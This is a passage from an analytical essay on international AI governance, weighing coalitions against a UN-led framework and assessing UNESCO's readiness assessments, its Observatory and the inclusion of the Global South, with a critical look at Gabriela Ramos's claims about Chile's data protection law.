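Coalitions can also compete with one another. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by then. In both, willing countries are going ahead, but neither group looks much like the race to the top that Ramos describes.

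### One centre or many

Several scholars share her doubts about a single global agreement. Roberts, Hine and colleagues argue in *Global AI governance* (2024) that rivalry between states and the poor condition of international institutions hinder the creation of an ambitious new body. They would rather strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues also favored a network of forums over one central body in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Their proposal is similar to the working group's "network of networks".

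By contrast, Camelli and de Mooij devote a chapter of *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to why the UN must lead. The usual argument is that the UN has legitimacy because it is the only place where all countries have a seat. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues describe the choice of the next Secretary-General as critical for AI.

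A coalition may leave out the United States and China, while a UN forum includes both but cannot make them agree to anything. The UN's advantage of including both may not last, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest a middle course, in which the UN would write a common baseline for safety out of existing texts, including the OECD AI Principles, the G7 code and the Recommendation. Small groups of countries would then run joint trials of their rules and publish the results. This would suit Ramos's approach rather well, since the UN would set a shared reference point and willing countries would do the practical work. But Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds. The existing texts are mostly broad principles, so those thresholds would still have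 to be negotiated.

### Since leaving UNESCO

Ramos has said little in public about AI governance since her candidacy ended in August 2025. In March 2025, Project Syndicate's author page for her listed two articles, one from 2019 and the 2022 piece with Mazzucato, and there is no confirmed article by her there from 2026. In the IE University podcast *Gabriela Ramos on Mexico, Multilateralism, and the Fight for Gender Equality*, she discusses the weakening of the multilateral system and the effort needed to keep countries cooperating. Her comments are consistent with the 2025 interview, and there is no sign that she has changed her mind about coalitions.

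Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, has asked for the kind of agreement Ramos doubted. At the summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that companies must be accountable too, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Ramos had made the comparison with medicines in 2023.

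A year is very little time. UNESCO took two years to produce its voluntary Recommendation after its members ordered a draft, and the UN took eleven months after the Compact just to agree on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. Guterres's plan also fails Ramos's test for now, because it lacks the support it needs from major players. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that makes it voluntary for developers to give the US government early access to advanced models and rules out mandatory licensing. Since the US government won't license its own developers, it is unlikely to accept international oversight of them.

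Ramos does not appear to have responded to Guterres's call. Her reasoning in the interview suggests that the countries that want a framework should start without the others and let them join later. The second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, would be an obvious place to find out how many countries are willing to start.

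## The Observatory, the readiness assessments and the inclusion of the Global South

A government may be willing to join the coalitions Ramos favours but have little to contribute, because nobody in its ministries understands AI well enough to regulate it. UNESCO's readiness assessments are largely for such governments, and its Observatory publishes the results. In her 2025 interview, Ramos cited the assessments as an example of multilateralism "that delivers".

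### Why Ramos wants more countries involved

Ramos argues that a few companies in a few countries build most AI, and that everyone else has to live with the biases in their products. In February 2024 she told Arévalo, who was writing for the Spanish news agency EFE, that more than 80% of AI technologies came from the United States and China, and that women made up barely 20% of the industry's workers. At the Paris Peace Forum later that year she warned that this concentration could widen global inequality, according to GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos*.

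The 80% may loosely restate the figure in her 2022 article with Mazzucato, which was a share of private investment rather than of technologies. Newer figures also show extreme concentration, but with a different distribution. Kraus reports in *AI risks making global inequality worse* that G7 countries received over 80% of private AI investment in 2024, China 6%, and Africa's 54 countries together 0.05%. These figures exclude state money, so they probably understate China's share. The Advisory Body found in its 2024 United Nations report that no developing country hosted any of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models.

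By June 2025 Ramos was more hopeful about access. She wrote that open-source models and falling costs had "democratised" it, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had proved that foundational AI no longer belonged only to Big Tech. Downloading a model is useful, but it gives a country no say in how the developer trained it.

There is good evidence that people outside the main AI countries get worse products. UNESCO (2025) describes farming tools in Senegal whose developers used data only from urban, French-speaking regions. The tools worked poorly in rural areas and in local languages. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Scientific Panel reported in November 2026 that there were large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them.

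Many of the same countries have had little part in making the rules. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Only G7 members could have joined all seven, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. UN Geneva (2025) later described the 118 as missing from global AI governance discussions "altogether". That goes too far, because the Advisory Body had deliberately left the Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions out of its count, and nearly all of the 118 had a vote on those.

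### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO launched the assessment method in December 2022 and published it as the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), with a foreword by Ramos. A government can ask for an assessment, or UNESCO's offices can propose a country. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians, because the assessors will need information from several ministries.

The national team that oversees the work ideally includes UNESCO staff, officials from the ministry responsible for AI and from other ministries, academics, and representatives of civil society and business. UNESCO also hires national experts, according to Media India Group's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy* (2023). In Chile, it worked with the firm Foresight Consultancy.

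The method is inconsistent about who leads the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with support from the national team. In the annex, which UNESCO wrote for its field offices, the national team leads and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate. Where money is short, one consultant may cover several countries.

After a launch event and some training, the assessors work through a long questionnaire. It begins with general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. The rest covers five dimensions:

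- legal and regulatory, including whether the national AI strategy has a budget and whether anyone has checked that it works
- social and cultural, including inclusion, public trust and the environment
- scientific and educational, including research spending and what schools and universities teach about AI
- economic, including the labour market and investment
- technical and infrastructural, including access to electricity and the distance to the nearest data centre

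Many of the numbers come from public databases, but the questions about policy require judgement. The assessors don't have to answer every question as long as they cover each category.

They present a draft report at a workshop, where a wider group can comment. Some countries consult much more widely. In Chile more than 300 people took part, including members of the public. In India more than 600 did, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. UNESCO then publishes the final report with a roadmap, drawn up with the government, that names the institutions the country should create or strengthen.

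After that, the government doesn't have to do anything. It can ask UNESCO for another assessment to measure its progress, but the method sets no deadline for following the roadmap or repeating the assessment.

### How many countries have begun and how many have finished

UNESCO was working with 50 countries on readiness assessments in July 2023, according to Media India Group, and with more than 70 in 2025. Ramos led the deployment of the assessments in more than 80 countries, according to her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. All these figures are for countries where work has at least begun.

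UNESCO does not appear to publish the number of completed reports. Chile's came out in 2023, Bangladesh's in November 2025 and India's in 2026. India was already on UNESCO's list of participants in July 2023, so its assessment took more than two years. Egypt's report was "not yet public" when the country's communications ministry launched the assessment, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*.

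The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs similar national assessments and does count completed and ongoing ones separately. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 completed since 2024 and ten more under way. Having two sets of assessments doesn't fit well with Ramos's claim that UNESCO and UNDP avoid duplication. The agencies do cooperate to some extent, since UNDP also distributes the report that Bangladesh produced with UNESCO's method.

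Most of the money for UNESCO's assessments comes from outside donors. UNESCO's 2025 account lists projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, in 15 countries, by the Japanese government in 24 and by the European Commission in 18. If no country is counted twice, these projects cover 57 countries, roughly four fifths of the total at the time. The assessments are meant to give poorer countries more say, but they depend on funding from rich ones and could slow considerably if a donor lost interest.

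In *Incentivos para la Inteligencia Artificial del bien común*, a 2025 presentation from her campaign, Ramos reported that only 30% of the assessed countries had fully implemented and coordinated their national AI strategies. More than 60% had no formal way to monitor AI's social effects, and fewer than 25% had enough regulatory capacity to supervise complex systems. She did not say how many countries these percentages covered. They make her claim about the Recommendation's influence on national strategies in more than 70 countries look generous. If the 30% applied to 70 countries, about 21 would have a strategy fully in place.

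### The Observatory as a mirror

UNESCO launched the Observatory in Kranj, Slovenia, on 5 February 2024, at its second global forum on AI ethics. It developed the Observatory's website with the ITU and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and the McGovern Foundation supported the work, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*. The site publishes country profiles and global statistics on matters such as AI incidents, investment and patents. It also has a "lab" where outside experts contribute research and policy advice, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority.

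ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) calls the Observatory "a collaborative and information-sharing platform". Ramos had larger ambitions for it. She described to Arévalo a mirror that would contain every country's diagnosis and work plan, so that people would see who was paying attention and who was not.

The modest description is closer to what UNESCO built. Only Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco supplied detailed information for the launch. Participation is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can stay out. UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the assessment as a diagnostic process "rather than a fixed rubric" for comparing policies. This approach may persuade nervous governments to take part, but it also makes it harder for a journalist to show that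 one country is doing worse than its neighbour.

The OECD's AI policy observatory has a narrower purpose. It collects policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, including some outside the OECD, and shows when each entry last changed. The OECD's entry *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), for example, shows that a national contact point added the report on 28 May 2026 and an OECD analyst updated the entry on 6 July. UNESCO refers its assessors to this database in its method for information about policies. The OECD site is therefore the better place to look up what a government has adopted, while UNESCO's reports can explain why a policy is not working.

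UNESCO's reports also go out of date. Chile's 2023 report, for example, predates the country's 2024 data protection law. UNESCO repeats an assessment only when a government asks, so a country profile that relies on one could stay out of date for years.

### Did the assessment change Chile's law?

Ramos claims a specific legal result for only one country, Chile. In the 2025 interview, she said that a Chilean minister had used the assessment and realised that the country had "significant gaps" in its data privacy laws. "Thanks to that process, they reformed them", she said, calling the result "massive".

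The dates don't support this. President Michelle Bachelet's government sent the data protection bill to Congress in March 2017, to overhaul a 1999 law. That was more than four years before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation and more than five before it launched the assessment method. The catalogue entry for UNESCO's assessment report, *Chile*, dates it to 2023. Congress approved the bill in August 2024, and the government published it that December as Law 21.719.

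Chile's government had evidently noticed the gaps long before the assessment. The EU's data protection regulation is a likelier influence on the 2017 bill than the assessment is. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the regulation as an increasingly accepted model around the world.

The assessment may still have helped the bill through its last stages. When UNESCO announced the report, it recommended stronger data protection and cybersecurity laws, and Congress was still working on the bill. A minister could have used that recommendation to argue for passing it. To show that the report helped, Ramos would need to point to a lawmaker whose vote it changed or a clause that was revised because of it, and she mentions neither.

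UNESCO's influence is more likely to be found in Chile's national AI policy, which the government updated in 2024, because advising on that update was one of the project's stated aims. UNESCO's later account of the Chilean findings also puts more weight on ministries' failure to coordinate well enough to share good data safely, a problem that a new privacy law does not solve by itself.

### Objections to the assessments

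Governments help assess themselves, which gives them a chance to soften the findings. Ministries sit on the national team and provide information that the assessors depend on. El Salvador's national AI agency worked with UNESCO on a report that presents the country as a regional leader on some indicators, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

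Some of the reports are unflattering, though. South Africa's report found that only 15% of the population had basic computer skills, against a world average of about 44%. Kenya's found that internet connectivity reached 17% of people in rural areas and 44% in towns. But a ministry has little reason to hide such figures, which may even help it ask for money. A government would find it harder to admit that it profiles its citizens without telling them, and an assessor who needs its cooperation is badly placed to press it on this.

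A bad result also has no direct consequences. UNESCO can offer expert advice through its network of AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, but it can't make a government spend money on the roadmap. Ramos would probably defend this, since she took the same approach in her work on racism. The approach makes sense for governments that want to improve but lack the means, which probably describes many of those that volunteer. It does very little about governments that don't want to change.

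A more basic problem is that a country can be well prepared and still have no influence over the companies that build the most advanced models. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Schoemaker (2026) argues that countries that will probably never host such a company now have to choose between approaches designed by the United States, China and the UN. An assessment can help a government choose more carefully, but it doesn't give it other approaches to choose from.

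One of Ramos's two answers to this is to work with willing companies. She says that UNESCO is working with many of the big platforms, and that some "genuinely want to engage" and help to create a stable environment. UNESCO also has a business council where companies exchange experience on AI ethics. But Ramos wrote in her foreword to the assessment method that the Recommendation rests on the belief that self-regulation "is insufficient", and by that standard voluntary cooperation can't be enough.

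Her other answer, public purchasing, is more convincing. She told Arévalo that governments can't check every developer, but that their purchases usually amount to about 12% of GDP. Governments could refuse to buy AI that discriminates against women or the poor. Only a small part of that 12% goes on AI, and a small country may not matter much to a large supplier. Still, a government could make its conditions more precise by testing products itself. The Scientific Panel points out that countries can work with native speakers to develop tests of how AI systems perform in their own languages. A health ministry with such a test could reject a chatbot that gave unsafe advice in a local language, wherever the company was based.

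### Who takes part and who learns from whom

Civil society groups complain that the Global South is still poorly represented. Derechos Digitales' *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance*, a statement by a Latin American digital rights organisation ahead of the Global Dialogue, describes a "prominent lack of participation" by the region's counterparts across the Global South, especially civil society. The organisation, which has followed these discussions since 2019, wanted the UN to explain how it chose speakers and to give civil society a part in defining the results.

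UNESCO had already launched a network for civil society and academia in Bangkok in June 2025, as Media Rights Agenda reported. Such a network can bring more people into the discussion without giving them any power over the decisions. In Geneva in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat at the table". Her answer began with the reminder that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

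Ramos hopes that countries will learn from one another. She says that the countries doing assessments exchange strategies "not from a place of hierarchy, but of solidarity", and that cooperation within the Global South avoids the "legacy baggage" of relations between rich and poor countries. She mentions forums where ministers from Chile, Kenya, Mozambique and Cambodia studied each other's reforms. She does not name a reform that any of them adopted from another, so her examples are evidence of contact more than of learning. UNESCO has at least created opportunities for such learning, including regional meetings and a peer review of the assessments at its 2025 forum.

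Latin American governments have used such contact to reach regional agreements. Their ministers adopted the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics in October 2023, at a summit that UNESCO organised with Chile's government and CAF, the region's development bank. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* reports that twenty countries have also agreed on a regional plan that includes a new expert group on disinformation.

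Africa has gone further in writing its own standard. Okolo and Raji explain that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which is not binding, classifies risks in its own way, with separate categories for environmental damage and threats to African values, partly because of the continent's experience with pollution from mining and oil. By July 2025, 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies. Writing a standard is a more ambitious kind of inclusion than a readiness assessment, in which a country measures itself against an existing text. The two can work together, since African governments also helped to negotiate the Recommendation and can use an assessment to check whether they have the staff and laws to carry out their own strategies.
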